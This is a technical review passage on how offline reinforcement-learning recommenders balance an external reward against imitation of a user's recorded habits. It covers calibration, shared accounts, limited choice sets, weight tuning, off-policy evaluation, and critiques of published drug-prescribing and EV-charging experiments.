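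The later paper *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) trains several critics and weights imitation of each demonstrated action by the estimated probability that it is better than the actor's own choice. If the demonstrated action's estimated value is higher by 1, the weight is 0.98 when the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, and 0.58 when it is 5. An earlier method would copy the demonstration at full weight in both cases. In a simulated block-stacking task, the new method succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 6% for an existing approach. However, the weight reflects uncertainty about an action's value, not about what the person would do. Once the critics agree that a driver's habit is inferior, the weight on it falls toward zero. This suits a robot learning from clumsy demonstrations,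 but not a regulariser meant to preserve the driver's tastes when the reward is incomplete.

### Calibration

A reference policy is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that when it gives a station a probability of 30%, the driver goes there about 30% of the time. A model can rank stations perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. This matters because the penalty uses the probabilities themselves. If the true share of a station is 10% and the clone gives it 1%, always recommending that station raises the penalty by an extra $\alpha\log 10$, or about $2.3\alpha$.

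The natural check is to hold back each driver's latest charges and compare them with the predictions. The same comparison can be used to set the prior strength. Suppose drivers in the town whose first three charges were all at one station return there for the fourth 80% of the time. Add-one smoothing predicted 36%. With equal population shares, the blended estimate gives 80% when $\kappa$ is about 0.9 instead of 8.

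A standard way to correct an overconfident neural clone is to divide all its scores by a constant $T$, chosen on the held-back data. With $T=2$, shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. *Conf-GNNRec* (2025) addresses overconfidence in recommenders built on graph neural networks. It leaves ratings below a user's average unchanged, compresses higher ones with a logarithm, and adds a training penalty for confident mistakes.

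Checks that pool data from many drivers can hide errors about individuals. If a model gives two drivers each a 50% chance of returning to A, but their true rates are 90% and 10%, the pooled frequency matches the model's prediction while the penalty is wrong for both drivers. With only three charges from each driver, no test on one driver's record could detect the error.

Recommender researchers also use "calibrated" in a different sense. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) defines the goal as recommendations that match the mix in the user's history, usually the mix of a single feature such as film genre. A system calibrated in this sense would send the made-up driver to A 70% of the time. A very strong regulariser produces the same behaviour, which doesn't show whether 70% was a good estimate.

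### Several drivers on one account

When two people share a car, their choices go into one record. Suppose the first chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%, the second does the reverse, and they drive equally often. The record then has A and B at 50% each, which describes neither driver. When the first person is driving, the penalty for always recommending B should be $\log 10=2.3$, but it is only $\log 2=0.69$ when calculated from the joint record.

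Giving the clone inputs that indicate who is driving solves part of the problem. If the first person makes 80% of the weekday evening charges, a clone that receives the day and hour as inputs assigns A a probability of 74% on those evenings. A designer can also model the account as a mixture of user types and update the probability of each type from recent choices, a structure that *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* allows for.

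For continuous actions, a single-peaked clone of a shared record has the same problem as the bell curve that suggested 13:00. The diffusion clone that Gao and colleagues use can represent both people's habits, but it doesn't identify who is at the wheel, so it may still pull toward the other person's habit.

### Taste and opportunity

A record shows what someone chose from the options available at the time. *Mind the Gap* (Hüttel, Rodrigues and Pereira, 2023) examines how much this distorts charging data. A station with two plugs cannot record more than two cars charging at once, however many drivers want to use it, and an operator's log omits drivers who went to a competitor. Using GPS traces from cars in Copenhagen, the study found that such limits hid some demand up to 61% of the time in parts of the city. It changed the model's likelihood so that, when a station was full, the model used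 the probability that demand was at least the recorded amount, instead of exactly that amount. Models with this change estimated the true demand better.

They modelled demand at stations, but individual records have the same defect. Suppose A was free on 60 of a driver's last 100 evenings. The driver chose A on 54 of those and B on the other 6, then went to B on all 40 evenings when A was full. The raw shares are 54% and 46%, which suggest near indifference. On evenings when both were free, the driver chose A 90% of the time. A choice model recovers this preference by comparing only the stations in the available set $M$:

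$$\hat\beta(a\mid M)=\frac{e^{u_a}}{\sum_{b\in M}e^{u_b}}$$

where $u_a$ is the estimated utility of station $a$. The system therefore has to store which stations were free at each choice. In Li and colleagues' design, the server already sends this information to every car, so each car could save it with the driver's choice. Without it, the record can't distinguish this driver from one who is truly indifferent.

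People also can't choose what they don't know about. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) calls this exposure bias and notes that a missing interaction may mean the user never saw the item. Similarly, *Session-based Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that a choice shows a preference over the other items on display, but not over everything available. Models that store only the chosen item also lose the rejections. In an example from *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026), a user sees ten films and clicks one, and the model has no record that the other nine were shown.

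This can change an estimate substantially, as the example of the driver with three charges shows. Suppose the app had listed only A and B each time. The three choices are then evidence only about the driver's preference between A and B. If we start again from one imaginary visit per station, A and B keep their joint prior share of 2/8, now split four to one. A gets 0.20, B gets 0.05, and each of the six unlisted stations keeps 0.125. Add-one smoothing gave B and the unlisted stations the same 0.09, although the driver had rejected B three times and never rejected the others.

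Other features of the display also affect the user's history. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* adds that items near the top of a list get more attention regardless of merit, and that some users follow popular opinion. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes earlier findings that an item's record also depends on the alternatives shown beside it, which are usually popular for some items and weak for others. Choice models reduced both this bias and the one from unequal exposure. All of these corrections become harder when the recommender itself selected what to show, because its past policy then shaped the history.

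Whether to correct for which stations were free depends on the regulariser's purpose. If the reference policy is meant to represent the driver's preferences, it should use the corrected figure of 90% for A when both stations are free. If it is meant to show where the critic has data, it should use the raw record, because the critic learned from the 46 visits to B regardless of why the driver went there.

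## Setting the weight between reward and history

A designer who has a reference policy must still choose how much weight to give it. In Li and colleagues' objective, the effect of the history weight $\varepsilon$ depends on the units of the reward, so $\varepsilon=0.5$ isn't necessarily an even split between reward and habit. With the made-up driver's critic values of −2, −1 and 0, an imitation loss at this weight gives station C a probability of 0.44. If the designer multiplies every reward by 100, the values become −200, −100 and 0, and the same weight gives C about 0.99, because the imitation loss depends only on probabilities and doesn't grow with the reward. Restoring the original policy would then take a history weight of about 0.99. Recording waits in seconds instead of minutes multiplies the rewards by 60 and has nearly the same effect.

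### Normalising the reward

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this problem for continuous actions. If an action is a number between −1 and 1, the squared distance between two actions is at most 4, whereas Q-values can be any size. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, starts from TD3, an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action $\pi(s)$ in each state. It adds an imitation term and divides the critic's values by their average size:

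$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{w}{\mathrm{mean}\,|Q|}\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\right]$$

The program recomputes the mean on each small batch of logged transitions and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The default is $w=2.5$. Fujimoto and Gu write $\alpha$ for $w$, but their $\alpha$ multiplies the reward, so a larger value makes the policy follow the logged behaviour less closely. On locomotion tasks, values of 2 and 3 worked equally well, and scores began to fall on some tasks at 1 and at 4.

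For the made-up driver, the average size of the critic's values over past visits is 1.65. With the default $w$ and an imitation loss in place of the squared distance, C has a probability of 0.62, and multiplying the rewards by 100 no longer changes the result.

Adding a constant to the rewards still changes the balance between reward and history. Suppose every charge also carries a penalty of 0.1 for the time spent plugging in, the same at every station. With a discount factor of 0.99, this lowers all three values by about 10. The gaps between stations stay the same, but the average size of the values rises from 1.65 to 11.65, and C's probability drops from 0.62 to 0.08.

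The effective weight drifts during training for the same reason. A critic typically starts with values near zero and learns immediate rewards first. Its values grow as later rewards enter its targets. Much of this growth is common to every action in a state, because tonight's choice of station hardly affects next month's waits. The divisor therefore grows while the gaps between stations stay about the same, and the record gradually gains weight. If the critic develops a large error on one station, that station's gap grows and the reward gains weight. Using advantages instead of Q-values would remove the common part but not the effect of the error.

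Springenberg and colleagues train the actor to imitate its own actions, weighted by the exponential of their value, so both terms of their objective are log-likelihoods. In their experience, this makes the weight relatively easy to set. The best policy for such a sum is a weighted average of the two targets, with weight $\varepsilon$ on the record. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, station A therefore keeps at least half of its 70% share at any reward scale. If the values are not divided by a temperature before exponentiation, repeated training settles at a 41% share for C, and multiplying the values by 100 raises this only to 52.5%.

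### Searching for a fixed weight

Most methods still use a fixed weight that their designers find by search, and normalisation hasn't removed the need to search. Chae and colleagues normalise the critic's values but still use actor weights from 0.0003 to 10 across their tasks. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) searches from 1 to 1,000, then narrows the range for each task, and leaves automatic adjustment to future work. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) lists separately tuned weights for each reward function it compares, which makes sense if a weight has meaning only relative to a reward.

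Srinivasan and Knottenbelt are an exception, using a coefficient of 1 on every task. On most locomotion datasets, their method scores about as well as ReBRAC, whose weights were tuned for each dataset. But their objective has the same optimum as a reverse KL penalty with $\alpha=1$, so the policy still depends on the reward's scale. A coefficient that suits these benchmarks may not suit a reward measured in minutes of waiting.

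A fixed weight can make the actor choose a worse action even when the values are right. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on a task where the best action is the point (0, 0) and the logged actions scatter around (2, 2). Three kinds of imitation term kept the actor from reaching the best action. TD3+BC's formula illustrates the size of the effect. An action's value is minus its squared distance from (0, 0). This value averages −10 over the log, so the default setting multiplies the values by 0.25. The best compromise between value and imitation is then (1.6, 1.6), only a fifth of the way from the centre of the log to the best action.

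The actor and the critic can also have different weights. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built ReBRAC from TD3+BC by adding a critic penalty with its own weight, deeper networks and other changes. They then removed one feature at a time and averaged the scores over three groups of D4RL tasks.

| Version | Average score |
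|---|---|
| Full ReBRAC | 72.2 |
| One shared weight for actor and critic | 71.6 |
| No critic penalty | 71.5 |
| No normalisation between the critic's layers | 38.0 |
| No actor penalty | 11.4 |
| TD3+BC with a tuned weight | 58.3 |
| TD3+BC with the default weight | 52.2 |

The actor's penalty is essential, but a separate critic weight adds less than a point and multiplies the number of combinations to try. The grid for maze tasks in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) has eight actor weights and five critic weights, which makes 40 pairs to try before varying any other setting. A designer with a limited budget would do better to use one weight and put the effort into a stable critic.

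### A divergence limit in place of a weight

As in Zhang and colleagues' BRAC+, a designer can set a divergence limit $\delta$ and let training adjust the coefficient. If $D$ is the actor's average divergence from the reference policy, the update after each round is

$$\alpha\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\alpha+\eta\,(D-\delta)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the limit for the made-up driver is 0.25 and $\alpha$ starts at 0.5. The best policy at that coefficient has a divergence of 1.11, so with a step size of 0.1 the coefficient rises to 0.586. It keeps rising until it reaches 1, where the divergence is 0.25. If the rewards were 100 times larger, $\alpha$ would end up at 100 and the policy would be the same. A constant added to all rewards makes no difference either, so a limit solves both of the problems with units.

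The theory behind the rule requires the actor to reach its best policy before each change of $\alpha$. *ARAC* (2025) takes the usual shortcut of running a few actor steps between changes. It acknowledges that this breaks the theory's assumptions, but cites earlier work in which the shortcut was stable.

The rule can fail when no policy the actor can represent meets the limit. For the driver who charges around either 8:00 or 18:00, the closest single bell curve covers only one of these times, which leaves a reverse KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69. With a limit of 0.25, $\alpha$ rises forever, and the reward eventually stops mattering.

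Wu and colleagues saw a similar symptom in BEAR, a 2019 method by Kumar and co-workers that limits the maximum mean discrepancy. At the recommended limit, $\alpha$ rose throughout training, which implies that the actor almost never met the limit and that BEAR was in effect using a large fixed penalty. Wu and colleagues then compared an adaptive coefficient, tested at five limits, with a fixed coefficient, tested at five values. Both usually produced policies much better than the partly trained controller that generated the data, but the fixed coefficient did consistently, though modestly, better.

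Recent comparisons are more favourable to adaptation. *DeFlow* (2026) compared five fixed penalties with one adaptive penalty on two robot tasks, training first offline and then with live practice. On the block-moving task, the adaptive penalty reached 48% success offline and 93% after practice, against 44% and 89% for the best fixed value in each phase. No single fixed value did well in both phases. On the puzzle task, the best fixed penalty offline scored 35%, against 23% for the adaptive one. After live practice, that fixed penalty fell to 0%, while the adaptive penalty reached 100%. (The fixed penalties' labels may be inaccurate, because the current code squares the chosen value.) Adapting the penalty therefore helps mostly by removing the need to find a new weight for each task and phase.

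### Weights learned during training

In *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) learn TD3+BC's $w$ along with the actor. The program takes a trial step with the actor at the current $w$, then works out how a slightly different $w$ would have changed the result. It adjusts $w$ to lower a loss with three parts: TD3+BC's loss after the trial step, a penalty for sudden changes in the critic's average value, and a similar penalty for the imitation term.

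They tested this on 39 D4RL datasets with one configuration. To separate the benefit of a better $w$ from the benefit of changing $w$ over time, they also trained with $w$ fixed at the final value from their method, and with $w$ changing linearly from 2.5 to that value.

| Setting of $w$ | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 | 57.0 |
| Straight line to the learned value | 66.7 |
| Fixed at the learned value | 71.8 |
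| Adjusted throughout | 77.9 |

About 70% of the gain comes from setting the weight at a better level, and the rest comes from adjusting it during training. On the simulated hand tasks, fixing the weight at its learned value scored slightly lower than fixing it at 2.5 (49.1 against 49.9), while adjusting it continuously scored 55.7. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with two actors, one of which supplies the actions for the critic's targets. Adapting that actor's coefficient instead of leaving it at 5 raised the average score from 75.9 to 83.0, and retraining with both coefficients fixed at their final averages did not reproduce the adaptive results.

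For a recommender, these methods have the same weakness as Zhu and colleagues' uncertainty-based weights, which shrink for habits that score badly on the external reward. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, $w$ settled near 0.1 on narrow expert data and above 10 on mazes with poor demonstrations, so the program imitated good records and largely ignored bad ones. A driver who regularly waits twenty minutes at A because of its café would have a bad record as judged by the reward. A weight that represents the driver's tastes must therefore come from something other than the reward.

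### Consistent habits in one state, varied ones in another

Suppose a driver chooses station A on 98% of weekday evenings and stations B and C on 1% each, but uses all three equally at weekends. On weekdays the critic overvalues C by 3, based on very few visits. At weekends C really is better, by 1. Limiting C to 10% of weekday recommendations requires a reverse KL coefficient of 1.25. At weekends the same coefficient gives C only 53% of recommendations, so almost half go to worse stations, even though the driver is happy to use any of the three. A coefficient of 0.2 would raise C to 99% at weekends, but on weekdays it would almost always recommend the overvalued station.

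A separate divergence limit for each state avoids the conflict. With a limit of 0.25, the policy can give C a probability of at most 14% on weekdays and 68% at weekends, however large the critic's error. Limits set separately for each user work the same way, giving fewer surprises to a driver with fixed habits than to one whose choices already vary.

Support constraints go further and consider only whether an action occurs often enough in the record. If the actor may use any station that received at least 5% of past visits in that kind of state, it must choose A on weekdays and can always choose C at weekends, so one threshold works for both. As with Goo and Niekum's threshold rule, the drawback is that a favourite station counts no more than an occasional one.

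A penalty can also approach a support constraint through repetition. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reference policy with the latest actor after each round. Unrecorded actions stay at zero probability, but the small changes to the probabilities of recorded actions accumulate. If the critic's values stay the same, ten rounds at a coefficient of 4 have the same effect as one at 0.4. Hu and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the process converges to the best policy that the recorded actions allow. With neural networks it was unstable, so they split the penalty between departures from the latest actor and departures from the record. The first penalty only slows the change, and the coefficient on the second determines the final policy.

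The evidence on support methods is mixed. Tarasov and colleagues compare ReBRAC with SPOT, a 2022 method that penalises actions with low estimated density in the log. After live practice, SPOT scored higher on ant mazes, averaging 92.4 to ReBRAC's 85.2, but far lower on four hand tasks, with 11.8 to ReBRAC's 100.1. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

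Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, train a network to output a weight for each state. In their version for TD3+BC, the imitation weight rises where the gap between the logged action and the actor's suggestion exceeds a tolerance, and falls where the gap is smaller. The tolerance widens over training, so the actor first learns to imitate and can later depart further from the logged actions. They also apply the imitation term only to logged actions with high returns or above-average value. The average score rose from 83.4 to 93.1 on 12 locomotion datasets and from 22.0 to 46.0 on six ant mazes.

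Both parts of this design raise doubts when applied to a person's habits. If the driver charges at either 8:00 or 18:00 and the actor suggests 18:00, half of the recorded charging times are ten hours from the suggestion, so the weight keeps rising even though the driver is flexible in that state. Selecting only good actions may prevent this by removing one of the two charging times, but it discards the habits that score badly on the external reward.

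Robotics researchers have used a separate weight for each state on physical robots. *BEE* (2026) gives each state a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ on a constraint that it learns from human corrections, and divides the whole loss by $1+\lambda(s)$ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce huge updates. The constraint's share of the loss is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which acts as that state's history weight. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the average multiplier on the imitation term rose above 1 early in training, then settled at about 0.3. By the same formula, the history weight fell from more than 0.5 to about 0.23.

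### Relaxing the weight in live use

During live practice, new data correct the critic's errors, and a strong penalty slows learning. Tarasov and colleagues therefore switch off ReBRAC's critic penalty for this stage and gradually halve its actor penalty. The average score over ten tasks rose from 55.0 to 91.1 after live practice, although the score on one large maze fell from 47.0 to 39.5. Luo and colleagues reduce their weights linearly to zero. After 250,000 live steps, TD3+BC with their weights averaged 64.9 on ant mazes, compared with 18.8 for the ordinary version.

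The best schedule for the imitation weight depends on the task. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares weights that start at 1 or 10 and then fall to zero. The larger starting weight made training much more stable on a simulated kitchen and a pen-turning task, but gave worse results on a large maze.

In these experiments, the penalty is no longer needed once the critic is accurate. If the penalty also represents a driver's tastes, a charging company could lower the weight as the critic improves, but only to a minimum that it sets by asking drivers or observing which suggestions they reject.

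### Choosing a weight from the log alone

Published weights usually come from testing many policies in a simulator. Fujimoto and Gu point out that this contradicts the purpose of offline learning. A single live test can also mislead, because they found that the performance of offline-trained policies varied widely between episodes and between stopping points in training.

To measure how much live testing matters, Tarasov and colleagues calculated the best score a designer could expect after testing a given number of randomly chosen settings. On the hand tasks, ReBRAC's expected score was 44.1 with one test, 57.8 with five and 58.6 with ten, while implicit Q-learning's rose only from 53.1 with one test to 54.1 with ten. On locomotion, implicit Q-learning was slightly ahead with one test (65.0 against 62.0) but behind after two. A table of only tuned scores would therefore show ReBRAC ahead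 on both sets of tasks, but a company that can deploy only one policy would do better on them with implicit Q-learning. On ant mazes, ReBRAC was far ahead even with one test.

The alternative to live testing is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's reward from the old log. The standard approach, importance weighting, multiplies each logged outcome by the new policy's probability of that action divided by the behaviour policy's. If the new policy always chooses C, the estimate uses only the driver's five visits to C and multiplies each by 20. More generally, $n$ logged visits are worth about

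$$\frac{n}{\sum_a \pi(a)^2/\beta(a)}$$

visits under the new policy. The table applies this to 100 visits and the policies that an imitation loss produces. "Share moved" is the fraction of recommendations that would have to change to restore the driver's usual mix of stations.

| History weight | Expected value | Share moved | Effective visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.55 | 7% | 97 |
| 0.5 | −0.89 | 39% | 23 |
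| 0.2 | −0.24 | 80% | 7 |

The estimate is least reliable for the policies expected to earn the most reward. The problem is worse for sequences of choices because the multipliers compound. At a history weight of 0.5, 100 recorded runs of three consecutive choices provide little more information than one run under the new policy. Using the critic's estimates avoids these multipliers but brings back the critic's errors.

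By contrast, the designer can calculate the share moved directly from the new policy and the record, without information about outcomes. A cautious designer could therefore first limit how far the policy departs from habit, then lower the history weight only as far as the effective number of visits supports.

### Plotting the frontier

A designer can train policies at many weights, rather than defend a single one, and plot each policy's expected reward against its fidelity to the record. The upper edge of the plot, the reward-fidelity frontier, shows the highest reward at each level of fidelity. Multiplying the rewards by 100 changes only the labels on the reward axis. The plot also makes it fairer to compare methods, since two methods with the same weight may depart from the record by very different amounts.

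In the table, lowering the history weight from 0.8 to 0.5 raises value by 0.66 and changes another 32% of recommendations. Lowering it further to 0.2 raises value by another 0.65 but changes another 41% of recommendations. The driver or the company should decide whether either step is worthwhile, using the plot to weigh waits against changed recommendations. The plot should include error bars on the reward axis, which would be wide at the low-fidelity end. Averages over many drivers can hide a few whose recommendations have all changed, so each driver needs a separate check.

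The ranking of methods can depend on how the designer measures fidelity. For the made-up driver, picking the best of four proposals from a clone, as in Lin and colleagues' method, gives an expected value of −1.05 and a reverse KL divergence of 0.46. The imitation loss at a weight of 0.5 gives a better value, −0.89, but less fidelity, with a divergence of 0.70. If fidelity is instead measured by the share of recommendations moved, the imitation loss is better on both value and fidelity, because it changes 39% of them and the best-of-four policy changes 46%. The two measures disagree because only the divergence counts rare stations more heavily. The share moved is the better axis if the driver cares mainly about how often the advice differs from habit, and the divergence is better if the worry is unfamiliar stations.

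## Tests on charging, prescribing and recommendation data

A reward-fidelity plot needs a reward figure and a fidelity figure for each policy, but a log directly provides only the fidelity figure. A designer can measure fidelity by hiding a person's latest choices and counting how many the system predicts. The log has no outcome for a recommendation that nobody followed, so the reward has to come from a model, a simulator or a live test. Most published tests of this design use a model or a simulator, so their fidelity figures are easier to trust than their reward figures.

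### Prescribing in intensive care

Li and colleagues took their charging objective, which puts weight 1−ε on reward and ε on imitation, from SRL-RNN, a system that recommends drugs for intensive-care patients. Wang, He and colleagues built SRL-RNN and described it in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation* (2018). They argued that copying doctors gives acceptable prescriptions but also repeats their mistakes, while a system that only maximises survival may recommend treatments no doctor would consider safe.

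SRL-RNN has three networks. A recurrent network (an LSTM) reads the patient's measurements day by day and keeps a running summary. The actor turns the summary into a probability for each drug, and the critic estimates the long-run reward of that prescription. The critic is needed only during training. The reward is 15 if the patient survives, −15 if the patient dies, and zero at every earlier step.

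Doctors prescribe several drugs at once, so the imitation loss treats each of the $K$ drugs as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$J_{SL} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\hat a_k\log\mu_k + (1-\hat a_k)\log(1-\mu_k)\Big]$$

Here $\hat a_k$ is 1 if the doctor prescribed drug $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mu_k$ is the actor's probability for it. When $\mu_k = 0.2$, the loss pushes it up with a strength of 1/0.2 = 5 if the doctor prescribed the drug, and down with a strength of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if not, before the division by $K$. The critic also pushes each probability up or down, depending on whether raising it would increase the estimated value.

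The data come from MIMIC-3, a public database of about 43,000 critical-care patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Wang and colleagues kept the 1,000 most common drugs and the 2,000 most common diagnoses and divided each stay into 24-hour steps. This left 22,865 admissions, and they used a tenth of them for testing. They measured the system's agreement with doctors by the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of drugs that both the doctor and the system named divided by the number that either named. If each names ten drugs and six match, the coefficient is 6/14, or 0.43.

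| Method | Learns from | Jaccard | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LSTM | Prescriptions only | 0.376 | 0.221 |
| Deep Q-learning | Reward only | 0.064 | 0.212 |
| Deep Q-learning with supervision | Both | 0.143 | 0.201 |
| Actor blended with a pretrained "guardian" | Both, trained separately | 0.363 | 0.202 |
| SRL-RNN | Both, trained together | 0.409 | 0.157 |

If each list had ten drugs, the reward-only learner would share about one with the doctor and SRL-RNN about six. This is strong evidence that reward alone doesn't reproduce ordinary medical practice. The comparison overstates what the imitation loss contributes, though, because the reward-only learner has no actor and differs from SRL-RNN in other ways. Adding supervision to the same Q-learning method raised agreement only from 0.064 to 0.143.

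Wang and colleagues also varied ε. Agreement was highest and estimated mortality lowest at 0.5 and 0.6. The peak in agreement is odd because an actor with ε at 1 trains only on agreement. The reward may have kept the actor from overfitting the prescriptions in the training set, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Why estimated mortality is not an outcome

No patient received SRL-RNN's prescriptions, so Wang and colleagues estimated mortality from the recorded test cases. They computed the critic's values for these cases, sorted them into narrow bands, and calculated the share of cases in each band in which the patient died. To estimate mortality under a policy, they took the average value that the critic predicted for it and used the mortality of the matching band.

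Suppose 20% of recorded cases with a value near 3 ended in death, and 15% of those with a value near 6. If the critic predicts an average value of 6 for the actor's prescriptions, the estimated mortality is 15%. But if the critic overvalues unfamiliar drug combinations by 3, the estimate falls from 20% to 15% even though the treatment works no better. Because the mortality estimate is calculated from the critic's predictions, it includes their extrapolation error. Grouping cases by value also mixes the effect of treatment with the patient's condition, since people who are less ill have higher values whatever their doctors prescribe.

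One of the paper's comparisons suggests that the measure is unreliable. When Wang and colleagues removed patients' age, weight, other personal details and diagnoses from the inputs to a simpler method that also combines imitation and reward, its estimated mortality fell from 0.213 to 0.184. Having less information about patients should not reduce mortality. They suggest that the method's critic, a table over grouped patient states, made it hard to learn a robust policy. SRL-RNN's estimated mortality did fall with more information, from 0.173 to 0.157.

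They also report that actual mortality was lowest, at 1.6%, where SRL-RNN's prescriptions differed least from the doctors'. This wasn't a trial of the system either, and the low mortality may be partly due to how they measured the difference. They counted the drugs on which the two lists differed, so there was less room for disagreement over patients who needed few drugs, and those patients were probably less ill.

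So the claimed 4.4-percentage-point reduction in mortality compared with the next-best method is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that estimated mortality isn't the same as mortality in a real clinic, and say they used it because it was the usual measure for computational tests. The agreement figures are reliable, but they show only that the system resembles doctors.

### Charging in Dundee and Glasgow

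Li and colleagues call their charging version RAC, for regularised actor-critic. Its actor is a two-layer LSTM. Only the actor is regularised toward the user's recorded behaviour, because the critic's target includes no penalty for departing from it.

A third network, also an LSTM, forecasts the wait at each station from ten earlier time steps. Its forecast goes into the reward:

$$\hat r = -100\left(\frac{\hat z}{\bar z} + \zeta\,\frac{\hat d}{\bar d}\right)$$

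Here $\hat z$ is the forecast wait, $\hat d$ is the driving distance, and $\bar z$ and $\bar d$ are that station's own averages. The factor $\zeta$ is 0.8 for the driver's most visited station and 1 for the others. An average wait and an average drive therefore score −180 at the most visited station and −200 at any other, so the supposedly external reward partly reflects the driver's habit.

Dividing the forecast wait by each station's own average can give a longer wait a higher reward. If a station usually has a five-minute wait and tonight's forecast is ten minutes, the wait contributes −200 to the reward. If the usual wait is 60 minutes and tonight's forecast is 45, it contributes −75. With equal distance terms, the reward is higher at the second station, where the driver waits 35 minutes longer. A company that wanted to minimise waiting would have to divide by one average for the whole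 city.

RAC's imitation loss has the same yes-or-no form as SRL-RNN's, but applies it to each station rather than each drug. This is stricter than ordinary cross-entropy because it also penalises probability placed on stations the driver has not used. If an actor splits its probability evenly between the driver's only station and a new one, ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of 0.69, and RAC's loss adds another 0.69 for the new station. RAC then divides the total by the number of stations, 44 in Dundee and 8 in Glasgow, so the same ε gives history a different weight in each city.

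Anyone reproducing the method will need the published code. The printed actor update uses the critic's gradient with respect to the critic's parameters, whereas SRL-RNN uses the gradient with respect to the action. The printed version gives no information about which station the actor should choose, so it is probably a mistake in the write-up.

New drivers have too few charges to train a network, so Li and colleagues first train the model on the earliest 5% of charges, pooled from drivers with more than ten charges, then continue training on each driver's own data. They split the remaining charges in time order into 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. The Dundee data cover 19,115 charges by 800 drivers over three months in 2018, and the Glasgow data cover 507 charges by 47 drivers over about five months in 2013 and 2014.

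The table compares RAC at ε = 0.5 with a Markov chain, which predicts the next station from the last one, and with ATST-LSTM, the best of five baselines. Precision is measured on the first recommendation, and the reward is the average value of the formula above.

| Method | Dundee precision | Dundee reward | Glasgow precision | Glasgow reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 0.204 | −327.8 | 0.163 | −456.3 |
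| ATST-LSTM | 0.368 | −164.5 | 0.294 | −196.4 |
| RAC without warm-up | 0.385 | −133.2 | 0.313 | −164.2 |
| RAC | 0.424 | −114.6 | 0.364 | −154.3 |

Warm-up helped in both cities. Li and colleagues describe its benefit in Glasgow as relatively slight, which is true of the reward, but first-choice precision rose more there (by 0.051) than in Dundee (by 0.039). Five per cent of Glasgow's log is only about 25 charges, so the shared model probably learned little from them.

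### Varying ε for the average driver and for five individuals

The sweep over ε shows the trade-off more directly. For the average driver, precision rose with ε and levelled off at about 0.5. The reward fell slightly until ε reached 0.5, then dropped quickly. Raising ε above 0.5 therefore lowered the reward without improving predictions of the driver's behaviour, and Li and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a typical setting.

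They then plotted the same curves for five drivers. The curves for three of them resembled the average. For one of these, driver 3, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.8 made the recommendations more like the driver's past choices but lengthened both the wait and the drive, which is the conflict the design is meant to manage.

Changing ε made no difference for driver 4. This driver already used stations with short waits and drives, so both parts of the objective favoured the same choices. A company could look for such drivers before tuning, since no weight can harm them much as long as their circumstances stay the same.

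Driver 5 was new, and precision stayed low at every ε. Li and colleagues suggest a low value such as 0.2, so that the recommendations depend mostly on the reward. This is sensible if the new driver has no strong preferences, but a driver with strong, unrecorded preferences would also have a short record. Using other drivers' habits in place of the missing history would be safer than barely regularising.

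### How far to trust the charging results

Dundee's drivers average about 24 charges each, which leaves about two per driver for testing, or around 1,800 in total. RAC predicts about 100 more of these correctly than ATST-LSTM, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Glasgow has only about 48 test charges, roughly one per driver, and RAC's lead there is three or four correct predictions, which could easily be chance.

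There is even less data for individual drivers. With two test charges, precision can only be 0, 50% or 100%, so the curves for the five drivers in the case study can't identify the best ε for each of them unless those drivers charged far more often than average.

RAC's precision for a list of five is 0.577 in Dundee, but ordinary precision can't exceed 0.2 when only one next station is correct. The figure resembles a hit rate, the share of lists that contain the right station. Recall for the first recommendation is 0.292, although precision and recall should be equal when there is one recommendation and one right answer. These inconsistencies affect every method in the comparison and may not change the ranking, but they make it unsafe to read a precision of 0.424 as "right 42% of the time".

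None of the baselines simply recommends the station the driver has used most. For the made-up driver, that rule would be right 70% of the time if the driver's habits continued. Most of the real drivers also kept to a few stations, so the rule could be a strong baseline.

The reward figures depend on several assumptions. The log has the time and duration of each charge but no record of when a driver joined a queue, so the waits are estimates. It also lacks driver locations, so Li and colleagues assume that each driver travels directly from the previous station to the next, which gives the wrong distance for anyone who goes home in between. They use the time between charges as a substitute for battery level. The same reward model that trained the actor also scores its recommendations, so any error in that model that the actor has learned to exploit raises its score. Li and colleagues state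 most of these limits and explain that they knew of no other public data on individual drivers.

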